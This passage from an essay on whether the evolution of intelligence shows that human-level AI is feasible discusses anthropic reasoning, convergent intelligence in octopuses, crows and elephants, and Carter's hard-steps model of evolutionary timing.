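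Whitmire is right about the coin, but in that case you would have seen the tosses even if they had come up tails. Life on Earth is more like an experiment in which a million people toss coins and only those who get three heads hear about it. Everyone who knows of the experiment has seen three heads, whether or not the coins are fair. Before life began, it was uncertain whether it would arise on Earth. But in a large enough universe, it was nearly certain that life would arise on some planet, and that anyone doing this calculation would live on such a planet.

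Whitmire also compares the origin of life to a person's conception. A couple has about an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If both kinds of couple are equally common, you can be 99% sure that your parents weren't using contraception. This is correct, and SSA gives the same answer, because both kinds of couple live in the same world and 99% of the babies come from one kind. But life is either easy to start on Earth-like planets in general or hard to start on all of them. We therefore have to compare two possible universes, and the analogy doesn't show how to do that.

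Even if Whitmire is right, the result gives little support to the evolutionary argument, because it concerns the origin of life, which engineers building AI don't have to repeat. Applying the same method to intelligence would give the same enormous factor as SIA, but only by treating Earth as a planet chosen in advance.

### The 2026 proposal

A more recent proposal agrees with Carter that our existence says little. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep Neal's rule of using all one's memories but add a step like the one in SSA. Their imaginary reasoner, Alice, considers the probability that she exists and that she is the observer selected from everybody who exists. If there are $M$ observers and each has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of being exactly like Alice, the probability is

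$$(\epsilon M) \times \frac{1}{M} = \epsilon$$

The number of observers cancels, as long as there is at least one. Alice's existence therefore counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers. If $N$ planets each produce observers with probability $q$, the probability of her evidence is proportional to $1 - (1-q)^N$, which is close to 1 whenever $q$ is well above $1/N$. With 10^22 living planets, her evidence is almost equally likely whether $q$ is one half or one in 10^15.

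Brewer and colleagues think Neal's method allows overly strong conclusions from too little evidence. With a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, Alice could spend her whole life in a cell and still become 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. However, they accept a mild form of the Doomsday argument that makes enormous future populations less likely.

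They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. If Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing else about the populations of Wales and the United States, her birth raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the class to all of Britain and North America makes no difference if she works with proportions instead of population sizes.

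This reasoning works well for countries, but it seems to fail for the evolution of intelligence. Their calculation uses a class of conscious observers. To estimate what share of living planets produces intelligence, we should arguably also include life on the planets that don't. Their rules for the class allow this, and they even allow reasoning about rocks. Their formula then makes Alice's being a person evidence that people are a large share of living things, just as her being Welsh is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of Britain's population. In the earlier example with 1,000 animals per planet, that evidence contributed a factor of about a million. They leave a fuller theory of reference classes to later work, and whether our existence supports the evolutionary premise depends on what that theory allows.

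### What this does to a forecast

Anna, in the earlier example, put the chance of human-level AI this century at 45% because she didn't know whether intelligence was hard to evolve. If she accepts SIA and finds a way to handle infinity, her forecast rises to almost 80%, the chance she gives engineers of succeeding if intelligence was not hard to evolve. If she uses SSA with a class of intelligent beings, or the 2026 proposal with a class of conscious observers, her forecast stays at 45%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that SIA is the right way to reason, she might average the two forecasts and get about 62.5%.

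These figures assume that intelligence evolves either on most living planets or on practically none. Anna may think one in a billion is more realistic, in which case SIA is much less useful to her. She would learn more from evidence not guaranteed by the selection effect, such as signs of intelligence in animals that aren't our ancestors.

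## Intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), clever animals outside our ancestry are informative for the same reason as echolocation in bats. A planet needs only one intelligent lineage to have observers, so the existence of observers doesn't guarantee that a second lineage will evolve intelligence. Biologists use the term convergent evolution for separate lineages evolving the same trait independently.

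Suppose a planet has 30 lineages that could develop complex learning, and the chance of doing so is the same for all of them, either 10% or one in a million. In either case, observers will find that their own lineage succeeded. The chance that at least one of the other 29 also succeeded is about 95% if each had a 10% chance, but about 0.003% if each had a one-in-a-million chance. Finding another such lineage therefore favors the 10% figure by about 33,000 to one. This assumes that the lineages succeed or fail independently, and most of the disagreement about animal intelligence is over whether they do.

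Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss octopuses, crows and elephants. The last ancestor that people share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The last ancestor they share with crows lived about 300 million years ago and resembled a lizard. The last ancestor they share with elephants lived only about 100 million years ago and was already a mammal, with a mammal's brain. Octopuses therefore provide evidence about far more of the evolution of intelligence than elephants do.

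### What the animals can do

Octopuses can use their eyes to guide an arm to food. *Hey Octopus, How Did You Get to Be So Smart?* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) quotes Lisa Hendry of Britain's Natural History Museum on a 2011 experiment with a transparent maze. The octopuses could see the food but couldn't find it by taste, because the arm had to leave the water to reach it. Most eventually succeeded. Some octopuses also carry shells to use later as shelters. However, the *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring animal intelligence notes that part of octopuses' reputation for intelligence rests on anecdote, and that tasks designed for land animals are hard to adapt for them.

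In the best-known crow experiment, a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This now looks less like sudden insight, because biologists have since seen wild-caught crows of the same species bend pliable twigs as they make tools. Researchers also disagree about whether crows that choose a tool in advance are planning.

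An experiment by the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder is harder to explain away, because crows apparently learned something more abstract than a response to one color. They saw a picture, then a color or sound that signaled whether to pick the same picture or a different one. According to Nautilus' *Why Neuroscientists Need to Study the Crow*, some neurons responded to the rule itself, whether the cue was a color or a sound, and neurons in primates did the same.

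Shulman and Bostrom rely on a 2009 review that ranked elephants with the great apes for tool use, number sense, empathy and recognizing themselves in mirrors. The mirror evidence is thin, because when researchers painted a white cross on the heads of three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo in 2006, only one used a mirror to find and touch it. Barton and Barrett (2025) also point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that some fish can use their reflections to guide actions on their own bodies, so passing such a test doesn't put an animal on a level with apes. An experiment in Thailand is more impressive, because two elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at once to get food, and they learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive.

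Octopuses, crows and elephants provide evidence about how evolution got from simple nervous systems to complex learning, memory and tool use. They provide no direct evidence about how neurons first evolved, or how evolution got from clever animals to humans. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists three possible explanations for their intelligence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from their wormlike common ancestor. It may be easy to get as far as a crow but very hard to go further. Or the ancestor may have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

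### Moravec's survey of 1976

Moravec's 1976 argument from evolution drew on octopuses as well as birds and mammals. He described a scene from a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl, retreats to its den and comes back several times, then pulls out the cork and eats the lobster.

Moravec's most important mistake was to write that every animal near human intelligence has about a hundred billion neurons. An octopus has about 500 million, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, and a raven has about two billion. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The correction helps the evolutionary argument, because complex learning and tool use need far fewer neurons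 than Moravec thought. It also means that brain size is a poor guide to an animal's abilities.

Later research has overturned several of his other claims:

| Moravec, 1976 | Later research |
|---|---|
| Seeing images takes a billion neurons | Mice do it with about 70 million in the whole brain |
| People and whales shared an ancestor 30 million years ago | That ancestor lived roughly 90 million years ago |
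| Killer whales have brains seven times human size, and elephants about six times | About four times, and three to four times |
| Dolphins may be as good as people at language | Dolphins can learn to follow strings of gestures, but nobody has shown that they have a language |
| Chimpanzees and gorillas can communicate in sign language at a low level | They learn individual signs, with little or no grammar |

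Moravec also noted that birds do their hardest learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, and concluded that birds and mammals evolved these abilities independently. Many neuroscientists would have disagreed at the time, and the question is still not fully settled.

### Did birds and mammals evolve their circuits separately?

Mammals do much of their perceiving and reasoning in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which has six layers of neurons. In most of a bird's forebrain, the neurons form clumps instead. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that the wiring was so similar that both groups must have inherited it from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

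The answer matters for the evolutionary argument. If the common ancestor of crows and people already had the circuit, both inherited it, and its origin could have taken extraordinary luck. If the ancestor had only simpler parts, evolution built the circuit from them at least twice, which makes it much less likely that such luck was needed.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested whether birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits separately by tracking when and where the neurons form. In these circuits, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain. The team injected chick embryos of different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and compared the results with mice and geckos. In the main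 bird circuit, the receiving neurons form first, while in mice, other neurons of the cortex form before them. The neurons also come from different regions of the embryo in birds and mice. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

Some of the parts do seem to be inherited. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, but that many of the excitatory neurons, which carry signals onward, have diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. They also found strong similarity among inhibitory neurons,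 but one group of excitatory neurons in birds resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, sides with Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, once a researcher in Karten's lab, thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better. Part of the difficulty is that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way, but development can change over 300 million years, so the circuit might now form in a different order. They also studied sensory circuits in chickens, so their findings may not apply to planning in crows. Separate evolution still looks more likely than not, because the timing, the place of origin and many of the excitatory cells differ.

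### How different octopus brains are

Octopuses evolved most of their brain separately from vertebrates. They keep most of their neurons in their arms, and an amputated arm goes on exploring for a while. Even so, parts of their brain are organized like those of other animals. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) maps cells in a region that octopuses use for learning. Signals there spread from a small number of neurons to a much larger number, then converge again. The learning centers of insects and the cerebellum of mammals have the same three-layer plan. The octopus version is unusual because each of its 22 million simplest cells receives only one input.

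A common plan could mean that this way of learning evolves easily, or that the wormlike ancestor already had a rudimentary version of it. According to *Non-visual photoreceptive brain specification in sea urchin larvae*, biologists still debate whether the complex brains of insects, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and vertebrates evolved from one ancestral structure.

A popular explanation for the large brains of primates is that living in groups rewards cleverness, but most octopuses live alone and many die after breeding once. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the sea floor. They found no clear link between brain size and measures of social life. The study shows only a correlation, and brain size is a rough measure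 of intelligence. But the solitary life of octopuses is good evidence that evolution can produce flexible problem solving without a society. The habitat finding also counts against Moravec's suggestion that giant deep-sea squid might be even cleverer than octopuses.

### What the common ancestors already had

Traits that evolved separately can still depend on easily overlooked features of a shared ancestor. Octopuses and people evolved camera-like eyes separately, and the octopus eye has no blind spot because its nerve fibers run behind the retina. Yet both eyes detect light with proteins called opsins, and both depend on a gene called PAX6, which the wormlike ancestor already had. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* suggests that this ancestor may also have had two types of light-sensing cell and two populations of neurons that its descendants still use.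 Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure feature could have made intelligence possible in all these lineages, and could have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

They considered neurons the most worrying candidate because they thought nervous systems had evolved only once. That is now less certain, because comb jellies, which look like jellyfish but belong to a different group, may have evolved neurons independently, though biologists disagree about this. The worry has also become less relevant to AI, because engineers have built capable systems from units far simpler than real neurons. They evidently don't need to reproduce whatever may have made neurons hard to evolve.

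### Would a crow's brain scale up?

A method that produces some intelligence may be useless for producing more. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If crows or octopuses rely on similarly limited methods, the ease with which those methods evolved is little evidence about human-level intelligence.

Barton and Barrett reject the idea of intelligence as a general ability that different bodies can share. They argue that an animal's thinking depends on how it senses and moves, so similar behavior in an octopus and an ape need not come from similar processes. Their argument is a good reason to distrust claims based on behavior alone, but it is less persuasive for crows, because Nieder recorded neurons representing a rule in much the same way in two very different brains.

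Crows and octopuses stayed well short of human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that their brain designs can't be extended. Their bodies and short lives may be holding them back more than their brains. A flying animal can't carry a heavy head. Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, but no bird has a 400-gram brain, so we don't know what that much bird brain tissue could do. Most octopuses live only a year or two, which leaves little time to benefit from learning, and they have no parents to teach them.

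### Did an asteroid do the hard part?

Another objection is that crows, elephants and humans all benefited from the same lucky event, long after their common ancestors lived. Older charts of brain size relative to body size show almost no increase while dinosaurs dominated the land, then rapid growth after an asteroid wiped most of them out 66 million years ago. Perhaps intelligence could evolve only after an impact severe enough to remove the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare early mammals and birds. If so, counting crows, elephants and humans as separate successes would be a mistake, because all three would have depended on the same accident.

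Fossils suggest that brains kept evolving. Scans of skulls from about 200 million years ago show that early relatives of mammals had brains roughly 50% larger, relative to body size, than those of their ancestors. An 80-million-year-old bird skull from Brazil had room for a larger forebrain than the earliest birds had. After the dinosaurs died out, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. It started rising strongly about ten million years after the extinction.

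But the objection is partly right, because the largest brains among land animals, including those of crows and elephants, evolved after the impact. Octopuses are a better test. *Giant genome of the vampire squid* puts the split between the octopus and squid lines at about 260 to 235 million years ago. Both lines have large brains for invertebrates, so their common ancestor probably did too, long before the asteroid. This is hard to check because soft bodies rarely fossilize. The same extinction killed the ammonites, shelled relatives that may have competed with octopuses and squid.

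The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs may not have required much luck. Asteroids of that size hit Earth perhaps once every hundred million years, and complex animals have existed for more than 500 million. Luck matters even less when evolving intelligence on a computer, because a programmer can remove a dominant group like the dinosaurs from the simulation.

### Why there is no second human-level species

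Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it. This could explain why we don't share the planet with several equally intelligent species, even if the last step from clever animal to human were easy. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and caused many extinctions, and no other human species survives.

A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose human-level intelligence could evolve from any of ten clever lineages, and each would take 100 million years on average to get there. If the first to do so needs 300,000 years to take over the planet, there is about a 3% chance that any of the other nine will reach human level in that time. Observers would therefore nearly always find themselves alone, even though intelligence was bound to evolve sooner or later. This means the absence of rivals is almost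 no evidence that the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence was hard.

The reply wouldn't work for a species that never took over. Dolphins have nothing to grip tools with, so however intelligent they became, they might never have stopped other species from evolving human-level intelligence. The reply also doesn't explain why no species reached that level earlier. With ten lineages at those rates, the first should have reached it within about ten million years on average, but octopuses or their relatives may have been clever for more than 200 million years.

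## What the timing of evolution on Earth shows

The evidence from clever animals doesn't cover the evolution of the first nervous systems or the last steps to human intelligence, so Shulman and Bostrom also looked at when steps in evolution happened on Earth. A lucky planet can complete steps that most planets never would, but only before its star makes it uninhabitable, and this deadline affects when those steps are likely to happen.

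### Carter's three times

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time:

- the typical time, which is how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet like Earth lasted forever
- the actual time it took on Earth, about 4 billion years
- the habitable time, for which the Sun can keep Earth fit for life, which he put at 10 billion years

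The actual time and the habitable time are surprisingly close, since evolution and the burning of the Sun are almost unrelated. Nobody can calculate the typical time from biology. It could be far shorter or far longer than the habitable time, and Carter thought the two were unlikely to be similar by chance.

If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, say 100 million years, it should have appeared when Earth was young. If it typically took much longer, most planets would never produce it. On the few that did, intelligence would not be especially likely to evolve very early, so the inhabitants would usually find, as we do, that much of their planet's habitable time had passed. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer than the Sun's lifetime to evolve, and that civilizations like ours are extremely rare.

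Suppose the typical time for intelligence to appear is equally likely to be a million years, ten million, and so on up to 100 trillion. Four of these nine possibilities are 100 billion years or more, so together they start with a probability of 44%. If intelligence has the same chance of appearing each year, and we reason by the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) with intelligent beings as the reference class, our arrival after 4 billion of 10 billion years raises this to 76%. Nearly all the increase comes from ruling out the short times. Our arrival date is almost equally likely whether the typical time is 100 billion years or 100 trillion, so the estimate of how rare intelligence is depends mostly on the longest time included in the list.

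### Hard steps and locks

Carter then asked how many improbable events led to us. A hard step is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable time. If a step has a small constant chance $\lambda$ of happening per year, its chance of happening within $t$ years is about $\lambda t$. When a second step can begin only after the first, adding up the chances over every possible date for the first gives $\lambda_1 \lambda_2 t^2/2$. For $n$ steps in order, the chance of finishing by time $t$ is

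$$P(t) \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, \frac{t^n}{n!}$$

Observers live only on planets that finished within the habitable time $T$. Dividing $P(t)$ by $P(T)$ gives the share of those planets that had finished by $t$:

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The $\lambda$s cancel, so the dates don't depend on how difficult the steps are. With two hard steps, a quarter of successful planets finish in the first half of the habitable time, compared with about one in a thousand with ten steps.

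The dates of the hard steps on a successful planet are like $n$ points placed at random on a line of length $T$. The points divide the line into $n+1$ pieces with the same average length, so the average time is $T/(n+1)$ both for each hard step and for the period left over at the end.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, explained this with five locks that a person must open by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The locks have one to five dials and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Everyone who tries has only one hour for all five, and we hear only from those who succeed. A successful person took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours on the five locks. The two easiest locks took roughly as long as usual, but the other three took about the same time as each other, although the five-dial lock normally takes a hundred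 times as long as the three-dial lock.

Only about one person in 10,000 would open all five locks in time. If the slowest lock took a million years on average instead of 100 hours, successes would be nearly 90 million times rarer, but those who succeeded would report about the same times.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that medical researchers had used the same mathematics to describe cancer since 1953. A cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would usually take much longer than a lifetime to occur in any given cell. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often acquires all the mutations it needs. The risk of cancer rises as a power of age, as the formula implies. This is good evidence that the mathematics describes some real processes, though not that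 the evolution of intelligence is one of them.

### How many hard steps there were

Shulman and Bostrom write that Carter's upper limit was three hard steps, but his 1983 paper gives one or two. He says that from three upward, the number quickly becomes harder to reconcile with the long time remaining. By his figures, the chance of a planet finishing within the first 4 billion of 10 billion years is 16% with two hard steps and about 6% with three. Three is therefore a reasonable limit to infer from his numbers.

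This surprised him because he had expected dozens of hard steps. The fossil record seemed to show an important advance, such as the placenta, every 100 million years or so. He decided that most of these advances were either easier than they looked or unnecessary for civilization, which egg-laying animals might have built just as well.

Later research reduced the habitable time. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and climate models suggest that Earth will become too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years, long before the Sun runs out of fuel. With 4.5 billion years used and 1.1 billion left, $T$ is 5.6 billion years:

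| Hard steps | Average time left over | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 billion years | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 42% |
| 7 | 700 million years | 22% |
| 13 | 400 million years | 6% |
| 100 | 55 million years | 3 in 10 billion |

Four hard steps fit the remaining time best. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's figure of 21% for seven steps and conclude that there were fewer than eight. That conclusion is too confident, because events with a 21% chance are common. The dates do firmly rule out hundreds of hard steps.

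Other estimates of the number of hard steps are similar. Watson (2008) put it at no more than about ten, with a best guess of four. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to between four and eight. He preferred five if all the steps happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. Hanson and colleagues also used the time life took to appear, about 400 million years. If that was a typical gap between hard steps, there were about 12, while the time remaining for life on Earth implies about four. They used six as a middle estimate. But life may have appeared early because it began easily, in which case the 400 million years shouldn't be treated as a gap between hard steps.

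All of these estimates assume that Earth would have stayed habitable for another billion years. Carter suggested in 1983 that some unknown change in the climate might have been about to end its habitability. If only 100 million years were left, the best fit would be about 45 hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom reply that many other planets should stay habitable longer. A star with 90% of the Sun's mass lives about 30% longer, and lighter stars are more common. With 45 hard steps, 30% more time would make success over 100,000 times as likely, so it would be strange to find ourselves on Earth rather than on one of those planets. This is a good answer unless unstable climates, rather than aging stars, usually end a planet's habitability.

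### Since our ancestors split from chimpanzees

The dates also limit how many hard steps can fit into a short period. The last ancestor people share with chimpanzees lived about 6 million years ago. If the final hard step was whatever made us human, and we count it as happening now, the earlier hard steps fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. Each then has about a 0.13% chance of falling within the last 6 million years. With seven hard steps in all, the chance that at least one of the other six falls in that period is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred since our line split from that of chimpanzees.

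If that is right, most of the differences between a chimpanzee's brain and ours came from ordinary evolution, without luck that few planets have. Engineers who could build something as capable as a chimpanzee would have at most one extraordinary obstacle left. But that obstacle could be of any difficulty, because we can't tell from when a step happened how hard it was.

The calculation assumes that a hard step is permanent once it has happened. But the animals that carry an innovation may die out, and it then has to evolve again. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) models a planet with six hard steps on which disasters could wipe out life until it had completed the third. When disasters struck at a rate of a hundred per habitable lifetime, the first three steps nearly always came close together on the planets that completed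 all six, because life that took longer between them was usually wiped out and had to start again. To observers on those planets, the first three steps would look like one, so they would count four hard steps instead of six.

Shulman and Bostrom had considered this objection and thought that plausible rates of disaster would not weaken the estimate much. A longer gap between steps allows more time for a disaster, but also more time for the next step. This reasoning holds for rare global disasters. If there were a hundred in 5.6 billion years, or one every 56 million years, and each undid the next-to-last hard step, the chance that this step came after the split from chimpanzees would rise from 0.8% to about 10%.

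Ordinary extinctions are much more frequent. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and an innovation that only one kind of ape had would disappear with it. A second hard step would then have to follow before the species died out, so the survivors should expect to find both steps within 6 million years. The limit of one hard step is therefore reliable only if the earlier innovation spread to many species or made its owners unusually unlikely to go extinct.

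### Dead ends

Some obstacles to the evolution of human-level intelligence can't be detected from the dates of evolutionary events. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets with life, but few have a design that can be extended to that level. The first design to evolve takes over and keeps better ones from evolving. If one design in a million is good enough, only one such planet in a million produces people, and its history looks the same as if there had been no obstacle.

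Hanson calls this a "try-once" step, because a planet gets only one chance at it. The mathematics sets no limit on how many of these steps there were or how unlikely they were. Shulman and Bostrom think dead ends could trap engineers too, though people are better than evolution at abandoning a bad design for a new one.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall studied a slightly different case, in which a hard step competes with an easier route to a dead end. The hard step then has to happen early, before evolution reaches the dead end. They suggest the genetic code as a possible example, since simpler codes may have been easier to evolve but less able to support complex life. An innovation that appeared quickly may therefore still have been extremely unlikely.

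### How rare intelligence might be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to quantify Carter's conclusion. They considered four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each one, they gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude of the expected wait, from a few minutes to 10^19 years.

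Before using any dates, they gave an 18% probability to combinations of waits that made intelligence more than 1% likely to arrive in time. Using the dates lowered this to 0.03%. It also raised the probability that the chance of intelligence arriving in time is below one in 10^24 from 29% to 89%. A chance that low would probably leave us alone in the visible universe.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit of 10^19 years, which the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. With three transitions, lowering the limit to about 250 billion years would give a 10% probability to combinations that make intelligence more than 1% likely. The paper considers a limit that low unreasonable, because some transitions may have required a rare combination of many parts. It compares this to a protein 300 units long, which could fold into more than 10^285 shapes. Real proteins find the right shape within seconds,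 but only because evolution has favored the ones that do.

This is a good reason to allow for very long waits before life existed, but a weaker reason to allow for them in the evolution of brains, which natural selection was already shaping. The paper suggests that language might have needed a particular combination of genes that were useless separately, but it also cites researchers who think language developed gradually.

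They also found that a second, independent origin of complex cells would rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years, but fossils of complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not. Adopting the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would reverse their result, since it gives less weight to theories on which few observers exist.

A typical red dwarf, a small dim star, lives for about a trillion years. If its planets were as suitable for life as Earth and stayed that way 200 times as long, the formula implies that intelligence requiring two hard steps would be 40,000 times as likely there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something must make planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times worse for life, which astronomers may be able to check.

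Hanson and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which expanding alien civilizations will eventually fill the universe and prevent new ones from evolving. Any civilization that finds the universe still empty must therefore have appeared early. The researchers calculate that without this deadline, more than 99% of advanced life would arise later than today, unless there were very few hard steps and planets around long-lived stars were unsuitable. No one has observed such expanding civilizations. If red dwarfs turn out to have habitable planets, Carter's model will need either these aliens or some other change to explain why we appeared so early.

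### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligent life typically evolves quickly, partly because he couldn't think of anything that would have delayed it on Earth. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that Earth's history provides several reasons for a delay, and that there may have been no hard steps at all. Its main example is oxygen. The air had no lasting oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history, and complex cells and animals need at least a little. People need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest places where they live permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history.

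On this account, each major transition came fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Life produced the oxygen, but it took a very long time to build up in the atmosphere. We live near the end of Earth's habitable period because only this late part suits animals like us.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. They list the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Other lineages may have made the same steps and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and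 nobody would know about them if they had died out a billion years ago.

A step can also happen only once because the first success prevents others. New life arising today would probably be poisoned by oxygen or eaten, and humans may have prevented a second species with human-level intelligence from evolving. So a step that happened only once on Earth may still happen on most planets.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any particular transition might have been waiting for better conditions. But he argues that this doesn't explain why the main transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with a typical gap about as long as the time Earth will remain habitable. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why geological changes would. He adds that if intelligence evolves easily, something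 else must explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations, and that Mills and colleagues don't say what.

The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. By Mills and colleagues' dates, the gaps between the five candidate hard steps average 840 million years and typically differ from that average by only 200 to 400 million. Hard steps happen at random times, so four gaps would be this even only about 2% to 17% of the time. People may also have chosen the candidates partly because they are well spaced, since even spacing is one of the published tests for a hard step. The match between the gaps and the time remaining is more persuasive, but it depends on the same list of candidates.

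Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. Even when they assumed that the last two transitions couldn't begin until conditions were right, they put more than 60% probability on waits so long that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. This result again depends on the longest wait they were prepared to consider. They also argued that any alternative must explain why the earlier transitions, as well as the last one, took so long. Mills and colleagues try to do this, but the required oxygen levels are uncertain. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record.

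We can combine the two accounts. Suppose intelligent land animals became possible only when oxygen approached its modern level, 400 million years ago, and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion years. Then we arrived 400 million years into a period of 1.5 billion years. If one hard step had to happen in that period, the chance of finishing this early is 27%, and if two did, it is 7%. So a late start for animals like us makes it less likely that their evolution involved several hard steps, whatever happened before.

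### The genetic code and language

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose that only two transitions, the genetic code and symbolic language, were exceptionally hard. Both involve a code and something that interprets it, and neither the code nor the interpreter is much use without the other. Genes contain the instructions for building the machinery that reads genes, so evolution had to develop the instructions and the machinery together. Similarly, words help only if other people understand them, and people learn much of what words mean from other words.

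They used game theory, the mathematics of interacting choices, to argue that such a system may have only a narrow route to success. A population that approaches that route slightly off course drifts away from it and ends up with something simpler. In 1983, Carter had suggested almost the same pair of possible hard steps: the genetic code and the final development of the human brain.

Two hard steps are compatible with the time remaining on Earth. But the proposal is a conjecture about why these transitions might be difficult, without an estimate of how long either should take. Something else, such as oxygen, would also have to explain the long wait for complex cells and animals. Mills and colleagues doubt that human intelligence was such a sharp break from that of other animals. Language with grammar is harder to find in other species, so it is probably the best candidate for a hard step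 in our recent past.

### What the dates mean for AI

The evolutionary argument depends less on how many hard steps there were than on whether engineers have to repeat them. Life, photosynthesis and complex cells all came before the first brain, and a computer needs none of them. If those were the only hard steps, Shulman and Bostrom's premise that the evolution of human-level intelligence is non-hard would be false. But the conclusion about engineers could still be true, because everything from the first brain onward would have been easy. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also work without extraordinary luck if it started with simple nervous systems.

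Mills and colleagues' account supports the argument even better, because it makes the premise true as stated, at least for planets that develop as Earth did. If the account is right, a programmer rerunning evolution could also skip the 4-billion-year wait for oxygen by starting with an oxygen-rich virtual atmosphere.

A hard step in the evolution of brains would be much worse. The dates are consistent with one or two such steps, however unlikely each was. Seven steps, each with a chance of about one in 10^143, would produce intelligence on roughly one planet in 10^1000, which is Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case. Observers on those planets would still see a history like ours. So the dates are evidence against explanations that require luck at hundreds of separate points, but not against those that require a few extremely unlikely events.

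The evidence from clever animals suggests that a hard step most likely came either very early, in the nervous systems they all inherited, or late, in the human lineage. Language could be a late step. If it was a hard one, a computer rerunning evolution might produce countless simulated crows and apes but never an animal that could use language. Language models avoid this obstacle by learning from human writing, which evolution could not do.

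## Forecasts that combine brain and evolution estimates with the cost of training

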